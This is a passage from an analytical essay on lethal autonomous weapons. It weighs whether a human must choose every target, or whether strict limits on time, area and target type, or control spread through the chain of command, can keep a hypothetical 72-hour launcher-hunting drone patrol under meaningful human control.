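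The campaign group Human Rights Watch takes a similar view. In January 2026, it asked states to add to their draft text a ban on systems that target people, citing algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity. It also wanted an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a Human Rights Watch statement delivered on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty repeated the request about human targets but said that this change could wait for negotiations. She also supported limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. Those limits would be largely unnecessary if a person had to choose every target.

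The best legal reason for treating people differently from objects is that a person can stop being a lawful target within seconds. A rocket launcher is military by nature, but it is unlawful to attack a soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) warns that anti-personnel autonomous weapons endanger wounded, sick and surrendering combatants as well as civilians, and could violate the ban on denying quarter (leaving no survivors). A heat sensor may detect a man lying in a ditch, but someone has to judge whether he is waiting in ambush or badly wounded. The ICRC also fears that police would adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

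There is also a moral objection to letting a machine select which people to attack, as it does when the weapon's target profile describes human beings. Human Rights Watch argues that most people have an innate resistance to killing, which comes from understanding what a death means, and that a machine cannot share it. A commander who never sees the victim may feel little of that resistance, but an operator who sees a man with raised hands may well feel it.

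Wood, in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), argues that the principle of distinction does not justify a blanket ban, because it governs how armed forces use weapons more than which weapons they may own. A commander could, for example, confine a weapon to a trench that holds only enemy soldiers. This is a serious objection to the claim that anti-personnel autonomous weapons could never be used lawfully. But soldiers in such a trench may still surrender, and the dignity argument does not depend on whether the weapon confuses soldiers with civilians.

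### Artillery, mines and long-range missiles

Armies have long killed people whom nobody singled out. A battery may shell a crossroads at intervals through the night to stop enemy lorries using it, although the gunners cannot see the road and do not know who will be there. A cruise missile that takes an hour to reach a headquarters kills whoever is inside when it arrives, and a mine may kill someone years after a soldier laid it. If control requires a judgement about each person who dies, none of these weapons meets that requirement. The gunners may even know less about the lorry drivers than the patrol's drone detects about a launcher.

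Defenders of this view can reply that, with the guns and the missile, people chose the targets: the crossroads and the headquarters. If the road is empty, the shell does not search for another target. The gunners can also check what is near the crossroads and hold fire if it is a hospital, whereas the patrol's commander cannot check what is near a launcher that nobody has found.

This answer preserves a real difference between the battery and the patrol, but it gives up part of the dignity argument. A lorry driver killed at the crossroads received no more individual consideration than the launcher's crew, and had no better chance of mercy. If the crew's deaths are undignified because nobody considered them as individuals, so is the driver's. The remaining requirement is that someone judge a concrete target in its actual surroundings, even if they know nothing about the people there.

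Mines do not meet that requirement, because nobody chooses the vehicle or the moment. Article 36 accepted this consequence in an early statement, *Ban autonomous armed robots*. The group wanted one red line for everything from anti-vehicle mines, which remained lawful, to the most complex systems, but said missile defence might need separate consideration. That position is consistent, but it would also prohibit the Harpy. Wood notes that a broad definition of autonomous weapons already covers anti-radiation missiles, automatic point defences and many loitering munitions. Armed forces would have to give up or modify weapons that many of them regard as lawful.

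Another response is to apply the rule only to human targets. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) cites the ban on anti-personnel mines as a precedent for prohibiting sensor-based weapons that target people. The precedent is useful, but according to the ICRC, states moved to a full ban on mines because of their indiscriminate effects. A weapon that reliably told soldiers from civilians would not have such effects, so its opponents would still need the arguments about surrender and dignity.

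The rule withstands the artillery objection better if it covers only human targets. A drone that hunts soldiers would then be unlawful, but the battery's fire on the crossroads could remain lawful because a shell does not sort people by a profile. However, anyone who accepts this restriction can no longer object to standing authorisations as such, only to those under which the weapon selects people.

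### What this means for the patrol

If a human must choose every target, the 72-hour order does not meet that requirement, because nobody judged this vehicle in its surroundings before the drone fired. A shorter patrol or better sensors would not change that, unless the order became so narrow that the commander had in effect chosen the target.

Amoroso and Tamburrini accept L5 only when the limits on space and time are tight enough that the targeting decision can reliably be traced to a person. They consider a Brimstone missile searching a small kill box a borderline case, and they would not exempt it. A patrol that loiters over 400 square kilometres for three days, looking for crewed vehicles near civilians, is much further from qualifying. To comply, the commander would need an operator to choose each launcher from the drones' images.

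If the rule covers only weapons that target people, it permits the order, because the order's target profile describes vehicles. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not be satisfied with this restriction, because the strike will probably still kill the crew and they treat crewed vehicles much as they treat human targets. If the commander replaced "rocket launchers" with "enemy soldiers", either version of the rule would prohibit the order.

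## The view that strict limits on time, place and target are enough

The ICRC seeks bans on two categories of autonomous weapons, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August. It proposes limits on the rest, and does not ask for a human to choose every target. Its reasoning is that a person who authorises an attack in advance can still control it if the limits are tight enough for that person to foresee what the weapon will strike. Under such limits, a commander may sign an order before anyone has found a launcher, but may not leave as much open as the 72-hour order does.

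### What the commander has to know

Article 36 wrote in 2013 that setting a mission's parameters was clearly not enough human control. Its 2016 paper, *Key elements of meaningful human control*, lists what else control requires. The technology must be predictable and reliable, and its users must be able to understand it. They need accurate information about the outcome they want, the weapon, and where it will operate. A person must judge and act in time, with some chance to intervene later if the weapon runs for long. The commander must be accountable for the attack, and so must the people who produce the weapon and supply the information.

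For a standing authorisation, the commander's information matters most, because the commander has to forecast the result from it. Article 36 argues that in surroundings of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer period always means less control. The surroundings must be similar because a commander may understand a wide stretch of sea better than a small piece of land. The commander's intentions can also change over time. A commander who wanted every launcher destroyed on Monday may want one captured intact by Wednesday.

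None of this requires a separate human decision for every explosion. Article 36 accepts that one attack may involve several strikes on several vehicles, and thinks this might be reasonable if a group of fighting vehicles is in a bounded area that the commander knows about. The more widely the group is spread, the less the commander knows about what surrounds each vehicle. At some point a legal judgement about the whole area stops being reasonable, and Article 36 concedes that the law does not define that point. The launcher patrol is near the extreme of this range, because its commander does not know whether there are any launchers in the area.

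Article 36's later paper, *Target profiles* (2019), explains why the forecast is difficult. Artillery applies force to a "where and when" that a person has chosen, whereas a mine or a patrol drone applies force to a "what", whenever its sensors detect a pattern that matches its target profile. Article 36 asks commanders to consider both the things they intend to hit and the things that match the profile. An anti-vehicle mine might explode under any weight above 150 kilograms, a threshold meant to spare people on foot, but the paper cites research at Loughborough University which found that a skipping child can easily press down harder than that.

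A commander who does not know what else matches a weapon's target profile cannot judge the risk to civilians. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. If it destroys civilian cars, the commander cannot use the excuse that nobody knew cars would match. A narrower profile would reduce such mistakes, though it would also miss more of the intended targets. Article 36 also suggests prohibiting profiles that change during use, because the commander would have judged a profile that the weapon no longer uses.

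Article 36 is also wary of the popular remedy of teaching the weapon what to avoid, for example by having a drone hold fire whenever it recognises an ambulance. It objects that this shifts the burden onto civilians to make themselves recognisable, although the law already presumes that people and objects are civilian in case of doubt. Commanders might also feel free to send such a drone to places where they would not otherwise use force. Article 36 suggests that they make their legal judgement as if this feature did not exist.

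### Three kinds of control

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, turned these ideas into a more general test. Under this test, users must have "reasonable certainty about the effects" of the weapon where they use it, and must exercise their own judgement and intent over the use of force. The report groups the ways to meet this test into three kinds of control.

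Controls on the weapon restrict its type of target, its time and area of operation and the effects of its munitions, and include fail-safes such as automatic shutdown outside a set boundary. Controls on the environment include using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out with fences, warnings or an exclusion zone. The remaining controls, on human-machine interaction, allow a person to supervise the weapon, override it or switch it off.

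These controls can partly compensate for one another. If the enemy may jam the radio link, supervision is less dependable, so the limits on the weapon must be tighter. If nobody can keep civilians away, supervision matters more. The report draws on a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, where experts worked through fictional uses on land, at sea and in the air. They found that no single combination of controls was likely to suit every case.

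But Boulanin and colleagues expect most uses to need all three kinds of control, and they doubt that limits on the weapon alone will satisfy the law in most modern combat. They think human supervision is necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings. They allow an exception for weapons used against objects in some narrow circumstances, where limits on the weapon and the environment provide enough certainty that protected people and objects are not at risk. An unsupervised standing authorisation has to fit within that exception, so on this account strict advance limits can be enough only in those circumstances.

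### Limiting the type of target

A limit on target type mainly addresses whether the object will still be a lawful target when the weapon finds it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August, proposes two additions to the draft that states were discussing. The first would prohibit any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The second, which earlier drafts had included, would restrict all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

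The ICRC explains the second proposal with the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move soldiers. The bus is a military objective only while it is used this way. A weapon activated during the troop movement may find the bus after it has gone back to carrying civilians. By then the bus looks the same to the sensors but is no longer a lawful target. A tank does not go back to civilian use. The ICRC adds in its position paper that some objects become military objectives only because of what the enemy intends to do with them, and that a general sensor profile is ill-suited to detecting intentions.

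The ban on targeting people follows from the same concern about status, because a soldier's status can change in seconds. The working paper also raises the practical concern that armed groups, criminals or terrorists might acquire or modify such weapons.

Rocket launchers satisfy both proposals, which counts in the patrol's favour. However, the second restriction makes the legal category more stable without making the drone better at recognising its members. The ICRC argues that objects that are military by nature are usually also easier to distinguish, and compares a submarine's signature with that of a merchant ship. A launcher built on a lorry chassis fits this argument less well, because it can resemble an ordinary lorry. The restriction also does not prevent a pointless strike on a launcher that is already wrecked.

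The first proposal does not protect the launcher's crew either, although Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that the ethical concerns about targeting people could extend to crewed vehicles.

### What the other limits do

A limit on duration reduces the chance that the facts have changed since the commander authorised the attack. If a road was empty at noon, the commander has some reason to expect it to be empty at one o'clock, but very little reason to expect it to be empty on market day. The limit does not help if the original information was wrong. If a scout reported a lorry as a launcher, a weapon limited to one hour could still destroy the lorry.

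A limit on area reduces uncertainty about which objects the weapon will encounter and what will be near them. Staff can study two kilometres of road in detail, but not 400 square kilometres. They can also programme the weapon to stay away from schools and hospitals. This works best for things that do not move, because a map made in advance will not show a column of refugees.

A cap on the number of strikes limits only the total harm. The ICRC cites the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions as a precedent. To fall outside that treaty's ban, a munition must, among other things, contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single object. The type of warhead matters too, because a narrow armour-piercing charge endangers fewer bystanders than one that scatters fragments. The advocacy group Article 36 admits that any numerical limit may be arbitrary, and for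 now prefers to require that the commander understand and set the number.

Keeping civilians out of the area does the most to make an advance order safe. In the earlier example, two of the 200 lorries crossing the area matched the profile by mistake. If the lorries are civilian, keeping them all out prevents both mistakes without any improvement in the sensors. It also reduces the risk to bystanders near a real launcher. A navy can declare an exclusion zone, and soldiers can fence off ground that they hold, but the patrol commander cannot fence off territory that the enemy is moving through. Leaflets or broadcasts might persuade some people to leave. Article 36 warns that this approach tends to make civilians responsible for staying out of the weapon's way, and Boulanin and colleagues stress that it does not relieve commanders of their legal duties.

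A commander who can deactivate the weapon can act on what they learn after launch, such as news of a ceasefire or a convoy of ambulances. The ICRC wants users of autonomous weapons to be able to monitor the situation and switch the weapons off in time. If this is not possible, the weapon should destroy or neutralise itself, with a back-up that shuts it down once it no longer serves its military purpose.

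A recall button is of little use unless someone is on duty to press it, and proper supervision takes more people than one might expect. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, in which the number of people needed equals the number of vehicles plus the number of payloads, plus one safety officer. A patrol of four drones with one payload each would need nine people. An army that chose autonomous drones to save staff would lose much of that benefit.

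### Mines that expire

States have already agreed to put time limits on some weapons that strike whatever triggers them. A 1996 treaty on mines and booby-traps, usually called Amended Protocol II, regulates remotely delivered mines, which an army scatters from aircraft or fires from artillery, rockets or mortars. The protocol belongs to the same UN convention under which states are now discussing autonomous weapons. It entered into force in December 1998, and the United Nations lists 107 parties.

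If these mines are anti-personnel mines, no more than 10 per cent of those activated may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a back-up that disables it when an essential part, such as a battery, is exhausted. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days. In a field of 10,000 activated mines, up to 1,000 might therefore survive the first deadline, but no more than ten could still work after the second. If 1,000 did survive, the back-up would have to disable at least 99 per cent of them.

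The mines expire without anyone having to remember them or send a signal, and a standing authorisation could work the same way. The drones' authority to fire would end at a set hour unless somebody extended it, so jamming the radio would not prolong it. A deadline recorded only in the commander's paperwork gives much weaker protection.

The protocol is looser on mines aimed at vehicles, which resemble the patrol more closely, and sets no number of days for them. Only "to the extent feasible" must remotely delivered mines of this type have a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up, so that they stop working when they no longer serve their military purpose. The precedent for a fixed deadline is therefore strongest for weapons that target people, and the ICRC would ban autonomous weapons of that kind altogether.

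The protocol also contains a 72-hour limit, but its drafters did not treat three days as safe in itself. An army may use certain hand-placed anti-personnel mines, which throw their fragments within an arc of less than 90 degrees, without a marked and fenced perimeter for up to 72 hours. The mines must be right beside the unit that placed them, and soldiers must watch the area to keep civilians out. The launcher patrol has the same time limit, but it operates far from any friendly unit and nobody is watching for civilians.

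The later history of mines also counts against relying heavily on such limits. States adopted a first set of rules in 1980, soon found it inadequate and tightened it in 1996. A year later most of them decided that even the stricter rules were insufficient for anti-personnel mines and banned those mines altogether. Drones can return to base and need fuel, so they are less likely than mines to remain dangerous for years. But a commander who wants to rely on technical limits should still have evidence that they work in the field.

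### Tightening the patrol

The table compares the commander's order with one that supporters of strict limits might accept. The figures in the last column are examples, because Article 36, the ICRC, and Boulanin and colleagues do not set specific limits in hours or kilometres.

| Limit | The order as signed | A tighter order |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Rocket launchers | Rocket launchers, with a profile tested against local lorries |
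| Duration | 72 hours | 6 hours, after which the drones can no longer fire |
| Area | 20 by 20 kilometres | 5 by 5 kilometres, surveyed that day |
| Number of strikes | Up to three | One, then a new decision |
| Civilians | Likely to be present | Absent, with checks that they stay away |
| Deactivation | No one has to watch | A crew watches and can recall the drones |

The presence of civilians is the most serious defect of the original order. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects. It argues that activating a weapon against military vehicles such as troop carriers is already unlawful, as an indiscriminate attack, if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. On this interpretation, the order is unlawful if the lorries in the earlier example are civilian and the commander knows about them, and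 shortening the patrol by a day would not change that.

Tighter limits also make the patrol less useful. The commander sent out drones because nobody knew where the launchers would be, and the smaller area in the table is one-sixteenth of the original. If intelligence is good enough to pick the right 25 square kilometres and the right six hours, it may be nearly good enough to find the launcher itself. The commander could then choose a specific target and would hardly need the standing authorisation.

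If a crew watches the drones and can stop a strike, the advance order is no longer the last human decision. The ICRC notes that the duty to take precautions may require a commander to use another feasible weapon or method if it would reduce civilian harm by allowing human intervention. The patrol's drones can send pictures to an operator, so the commander would need a good reason, such as heavy jamming, not to use them that way.

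Advance limits work best on their own in empty terrain. In a desert where civilian vehicles have no reason to travel, an unsupervised search of 400 square kilometres might be acceptable, because nearly everything that could match the target profile is military. The commander would still need recent evidence that the desert was free of civilians, and a deadline short enough for that evidence to remain reliable. The same order would be unacceptable in farmland with a village every few kilometres. A treaty that limited patrols to a fixed number of hours or kilometres would be easy to check, but it would be too strict for some places and too lenient for others.

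### When an order keeps being renewed

Suppose the commander finds such an empty area and 72 hours is a defensible limit there. The commander signs the order again each time it expires, until the patrol has run for ten periods. Although every order has an end date, the drones have hunted launchers for 30 days, much as they would have under an order that lasted until further notice.

Article 36 fears that commanders will stretch the idea of "an attack" until one legal judgement covers a whole campaign, so it insists that a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a new human legal judgement. The ICRC similarly requires even a large, coordinated attack to be a finite event with defined limits. Renewing an authorisation can satisfy both requirements on paper, so their value depends on whether the person who signs the renewal makes a new judgement.

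Careful renewal has an advantage over one long order because it gives people a chance to learn from mistakes. In the area with 200 lorries, more than a third of the matches were false, so with three strikes in each 72-hour period, the drones would destroy about one lorry per period. An officer who examines the strike footage before renewing would probably notice the first destroyed lorry and have the profile corrected. If the officer renewed without looking, the drones would destroy about ten lorries over the month. The cap would not prevent this, because it resets with each order and so allows 30 strikes in total.

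A bounded authorisation becomes open-ended when renewing it takes less knowledge and judgement than issuing it did. This may happen at the second renewal, or not even by the tenth. It has happened if the order continues unless somebody objects, or if an officer renews it without new information about civilian traffic or what the earlier strikes hit. It is then more accurate to treat the whole month as a single authorisation, and no commander could foresee on the first day everything that up to 30 strikes might hit over 30 days.

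A staff member who extends the deadline by radio while the drones are in the air has to answer the same questions as the person who launched them, even though the drones don't need to be activated again.

Two rules in the mine protocol suggest safeguards that a deadline alone does not provide. The first ties the working life of anti-vehicle mines to the purpose for which an army placed them. Similarly, if a drone patrol exists to protect a river crossing, its authority to strike should end once the troops are across, even if the order has 50 hours left. The second requires armies to record the number and type of remotely delivered mines, when they laid them, and when the mines will destroy themselves. A similar log for drone patrols could list each renewal of the order, who signed it, what information they had, and how many strikes had already taken place.

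## The view that control lies in the chain of command

A commander relies on many people to produce a 72-hour order. Engineers chose the target profile and tested it. Intelligence officers estimated how many lorries use the roads, lawyers checked the rules of engagement (the orders that tell soldiers when they may use force), and staff officers proposed the area and the hours. Some lawyers and military analysts argue that all these people exercise control over the eventual strike, and that the last moment before it has no special importance. They hold that a weapon can be under human control even when nobody watches it fire, as long as the people who prepared the attack did their work properly.

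Tim McFarland gives the simplest version of this argument in *Autonomous control is human control*, an ICRC blog post that does not represent the organisation's policy. He argues that because people write an autonomous weapon's software, the weapon follows a procedure that people defined. An army that uses one therefore replaces a decision somebody would have made live with a decision process people set earlier, rather than handing a human decision over to a machine. McFarland concedes that the human decision may then become broader and more like a policy, and that some attacks may still need considerable direct human involvement.

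### How little a pilot may decide

In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the same blog, Merel Ekelhof compares the usual picture of control with a routine bombing mission. The post is part of a research project that draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. In the example, an F-16 fighter pilot has to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs at night, through cloud and heavy rain. Other people have already approved the target, and before take-off the pilot receives a package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, the recommended weapons and an estimate of the harm to civilians.

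The pilot's main job is to fly to the zone from which the bomb can reach the compound. The weather hides the compound, so the pilot does not confirm it by eye. If the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may have permission to strike without asking again. The bomb's computer indicates when to release it, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or carry out a legal analysis at any point.

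This pilot is in the loop, but is close to Roff and Moyes's example of a person who merely presses a button when a computer prompts them. One could reply that the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target and so makes an informed decision. Ekelhof thinks this debate starts from the wrong question, and that the important one is whether the military organisation controls the critical targeting decisions. The organisation exercises this control through many people at different stages, an arrangement Ekelhof calls "distributed control".

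The case is good evidence that the person who releases a weapon may contribute very little, but it gives less support to a standing authorisation. Intelligence officers, lawyers and a commander had examined the compound, so the pilot could bomb it even though nobody in the aircraft could see it. In the patrol's case, nobody has examined the vehicle that the drone will hit.

### Where NATO makes its decisions

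Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, describes how the alliance's doctrine handles the earlier decisions. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, approves broad sets of targets and passes them to the commander of the joint force. The staff then work through six phases, applying legal rules in each. They analyse the commander's goals, develop and check targets, compare the available weapons, assign them, plan and carry out the mission, and assess the results. The assessment feeds back into the first phase, so the next plan should take account of mistakes such as the destruction of the wrong lorry.

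In any attack there is a point after which people can no longer influence the direct violent effects. Roorda calls the decision to pass this point the central decision in this process. For snipers, this point comes when they pull the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it comes when reprogramming is no longer feasible. For a platform sent to find and attack enemy tanks in an area, it comes at launch, perhaps long before the platform releases any munition.

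Whoever makes that decision needs to know the present situation, how it might change before the strike, how the weapon is likely to behave, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the mission require. If they are not convinced that the effects will stay within those requirements, they should postpone or cancel the attack. The weapon has to be suitable for the circumstances, not perfect. An odd consequence, according to Roorda, is that a commander may restrict a sophisticated weapon more tightly than a simple one because its behaviour is harder to understand.

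Roorda also separates a specific target, such as "enemy vehicle X at location Y", from one that belongs to an approved set but that staff have not yet developed. Some targets, such as mobile rocket launchers, may need an immediate response. But when one turns up during an operation, NATO staff still collect more data about it, and someone with the authority approves the attack. The drone patrol omits both steps. Its commander could try to compensate with a smaller area, better intelligence or a shorter mission, all of which Roorda recommends where doubt remains. But the doctrine puts a human decision between finding a launcher and attacking it, which makes it an awkward precedent for an order that removes that decision.

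### What the people in the chain must know

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, ask what the people involved would need in order to control a weapon. They name three elements:

1. People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
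3. Engineers design and test the weapon, and armed forces train its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

Horowitz and Scharre derived these elements partly from how armed forces already fight. When a squad enters a building to kill enemy soldiers, a senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorised the mission, and each soldier decides whether to shoot. They consider all of these decisions significant. The commanders may have had hours to think, while a soldier may have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant.

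Horowitz and Scharre use the same history to argue against stricter definitions. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, had asked that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and be able to abort an attack quickly. They answer that people have fought without perfect awareness at least since the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Those are fair points, but a rock lands within seconds, roughly where somebody aimed it, while a commander who authorises a weapon before any target is known may have to foresee what will be in the area on the second night of its mission.

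The second element is the hardest for the patrol commander to meet, because the commander knows only the class of targets. Horowitz and Scharre do not settle whether that is enough. The nearest case they discuss is automatic missile defence, but there a person supervises the weapon.

### Advance control directives

Some autonomous systems act too fast for people to follow, and others do so little for so long that people stop paying attention. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that a commander sign an "advance control directive" before such a system operates where people cannot intervene. The directive is meant to make the advance decision more responsible.

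The work starts well before the authorisation is signed. The commander, legal advisers and technical and operational experts run the mission in simulation at a speed that lets them think, slowing down a cyber defence and speeding up a long underwater patrol. They watch what the system does, change its settings and run the mission again. They must also consider what it will fail to do. For example, an uncrewed vessel might pass a stranded boat that it could have helped. Then they write down their decisions.

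Devitt lists nine kinds of content and leaves the details to each state. The right-hand column below gives invented examples of them for the launcher patrol.

| What the directive records | Possible entry for the patrol |
|---|---|
| The system's capabilities and weaknesses | Range and sensors; lorries carrying pipes may match the profile |
| The conditions it needs | Types of terrain, weather and traffic in which staff have tested the drones |
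| Authorised missions and their limits | Destroy launchers in the area for 72 hours, with at most three strikes |
| Legal and policy framework | The law of armed conflict and national rules |
| The commander's goals, values and attitude to risk | Let a launcher escape if the match is doubtful |
| Who is responsible for what | The manufacturer for the functions it designed; the commander for the attacks authorised |
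| Safety procedures | Stop the mission if navigation fails |
| Treatment of damaged equipment | How to recover a drone that comes down |
| Records for later review | Sensor data and internal settings at each strike |

In the field, the system compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and acts within the recorded limits. It keeps a log and sends it to the commander when communications resume. Staff can use the results to plan the next directive.

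Devitt's model is the advance care directive, which emerged in the 1970s so that patients could refuse unwanted treatment, such as tube feeding, near the end of life. A patient decides now for a time when they will be unable to decide. The decision carries more legal weight if the patient had the necessary mental capacity and held sustained conversations with a well-informed medical team than if they mentioned the subject once.

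Devitt wants commanders to meet similar conditions. If staff give a commander only the facts that suit their agenda, the commander has not made a free decision and cannot bear full moral responsibility for it. A good directive should ensure that whoever makes the decision has a real choice, understands the likely consequences and has the skill to judge them. The directive also gives investigators a document they can check the machine's actions against.

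Devitt admits that a large body of evidence shows advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation covers every situation. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for. But a doctor or trusted relative reads a patient's directive at the bedside and works out what it means in the circumstances, and nobody does this for the drone. Unlike a patient, who decides about their own body, the commander is also deciding about other people's lives.

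Devitt proposes that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified in a particular case, a directive should explain why and allow others to scrutinise the justification. Devitt does not propose that a signed directive makes an attack acceptable.

### Control when nobody is watching

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2026), Wood argues that people can keep meaningful control over weapons that are off the loop. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules for a weapon, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and holds that meaningful control depends on the policy loop.

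On this view, machines carry out processes rather than make decisions, so the question is whether a process does what some person wanted. People can limit the possible results through their choice of hardware, since a drone with one grenade cannot bring down a tall building. They can also choose the place, the time and the settings by which the weapon recognises targets. Someone who understands the weapon well enough to foresee its effects, and limits it accordingly, is using it to carry out their own will.

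Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or large farm machines. A competent commander would keep it out of farmland, or send it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving. If it still hits a bulldozer, Wood holds that the commander controlled the weapon but not every outcome. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing is in the same position, since civilians may be inside.

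Wood contrasts such weapons with "will-offloading" systems. With these, an officer who approves whatever a targeting program recommends may be in the loop but no longer be making decisions. A commander who has studied an unsupervised weapon and set careful limits on it may control it better than that officer controls a strike.

Wood's standard is less clear about the minimum that counts as meaningful control. Wood writes that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over it but uses that control negligently and criminally. Elsewhere Wood says that control requires competence and reasonable foresight. If the blind shot counts, so would an order to hunt launchers through a crowded city, and the word "meaningful" excludes almost nothing. Requiring foresight makes the standard useful, but a commander who signs an order whose effects nobody could predict would then fail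 to meet it.

Wood treats control and permission as separate, so a weapon can be under control and still be unlawful to use. Wood also thinks that responsible use requires narrow limits on place and time and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

### Soldiers with the same order

Suppose the commander sends a platoon instead of drones, with orders to destroy any launchers it finds in the same area over the same 72 hours. The soldiers are authorised to attack before anyone has found a target, yet few people would say the commander has lost control of the attack. Supporters of the drone patrol can fairly ask why drones should be different.

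Crootof (2018), in *Limits of Analogy*, warns against relying too much on analogies for autonomous weapons, because treating such a weapon as a combatant exaggerates its independence and treating it as an ordinary weapon understates it. Crootof concludes that the law needs new rules, since lawmakers cannot simply transfer existing ones. The comparison with soldiers is still useful for showing what a commander relies on when giving an order that does not specify a target.

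The commander relies first on the soldiers' judgement. Orders to people can be short because people understand what the orders are for and fill in the rest. Devitt notes that orders for machines would have to set out many more options, and recalls that a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster at Goose Green in the Falklands War. If the platoon finds a launcher in a school playground, its leader can wait for the launcher to move, ask for instructions or try to capture it. The drone can do these things only if somebody anticipated the situation and gave it a way to recognise a playground.

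Soldiers can also refuse an unlawful order or show mercy. Shany and Shereshevsky take no side on whether machines will outperform soldiers, because their argument for preserving that choice applies either way. Refusal also protects people from a commander who wants to commit a crime, since he would need a platoon's cooperation but could use drones simply by giving them the right target profile.

If a launcher's crew surrender by climbing down with their hands raised, soldiers can see that they may no longer attack the crew. The vehicle would still match the drone's target profile, because the surrender doesn't change its outline, engine heat or launch tubes.

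Real soldiers often fall short of this. Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a clear-sighted, rational soldier who does not exist, because emotion and bias distort decisions in combat. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) proposes a comparative test: an autonomous weapon is permissible in a given situation only if it can comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers. Autonomous weapons may be decades away from passing this test in close fighting in dense cities, or may never pass it. They are more likely to pass it in combat in the air and at sea.

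This is a strong reply to the point about judgement when the main task is to recognise an object correctly. It is a weaker reply to the point about refusal, because a drone could recognise every launcher perfectly and still carry out an order that decent soldiers would refuse.

The analogy therefore holds only in part. It shows that a commander can authorise an attack before a target exists without giving up control, but the commander can leave much of a platoon's order open because other people will look at each target. Without them, the order has to include whatever they would have contributed. Roorda describes NATO commanders doing something similar with their own units, setting lenient limits for those they trust to comply and strict limits for the others. By that reasoning, an order that is acceptable for a platoon may be far too open for a drone. The difference is smallest where soldiers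 would have little to add, as with an attack on a warship in an empty sea, and much larger on roads that civilians use.

### When everyone controls a part

Suppose the drone destroys a lorry carrying pipes and kills the driver. The engineers had warned about pipes in an annex to their test report. The intelligence officer had supplied last month's traffic figures because there were no newer ones. The lawyer approved the order on the basis of those figures, and the commander trusted the engineers, the intelligence officer and the lawyer. Each person controlled part of the attack and can blame somebody else for the driver's death.

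Horowitz and Scharre argue that people are responsible for their own part, and that relying on colleagues must not turn into blind trust. They also want one clearly identifiable person to decide whether to use lethal force. Devitt considers whether a planning team could share responsibility, but insists on tying acts of war to specific people. Devitt proposes that the commander who signs a directive have detailed knowledge of the system, and that more senior commanders understand its main decision points. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* suggests that operators may have the least control of anyone, because they face fatigue, information overload and machines that act too fast. It therefore calls on states to specify who exercises judgement, when and where.

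These measures make it harder for people to shift blame onto one another, though whether a court could convict any of them is a separate question. They do not guarantee that somebody made every necessary judgement. One way to check is to list the questions an attack raises and identify who answered each. In Ekelhof's mission, people other than the pilot judged whether the compound was military and estimated the harm to civilians. For the patrol, the commander judged that launchers were worth destroying, and the engineers judged how well the profile described them. But nobody judged whether the particular vehicle was a launcher, or who was standing next to it. The objection about shared control is most serious here, because the staff divided up the work without assigning that judgement to anyone.

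### Preparing the patrol properly

On this view, whether the 72-hour order is acceptable depends on how the staff prepared it. If nobody tested the target profile against local lorries, the commander could not reasonably be convinced that the effects would be lawful, and Roorda would advise postponing the launch.

Better preparation could greatly reduce the share of mistaken matches. In the earlier example, the profile matched on average 3.6 launchers and two lorries. Suppose the staff discover this in simulation and require a match from a second sensor before a drone fires. If the second sensor accepts 90 per cent of the launchers and 10 per cent of the lorries that passed the first check, the drones would match 3.24 launchers and 0.2 lorries on average. About one match in 17 would then be a lorry, down from more than one in three. The gain would be smaller if a load of pipes that passes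 the first check usually passes the second as well. Even so, engineers could prevent more mistakes this way than a tired operator would catch.

The second sensor does not protect a family that has stopped beside a real launcher. To do that, staff would still need an area without civilians, a warhead that affects only a very small area, or a person who checks for civilians before the drone fires. Supporters of this view therefore ask for many of the limits that the ICRC and Article 36 want, though they would let staff choose the combination for each mission.

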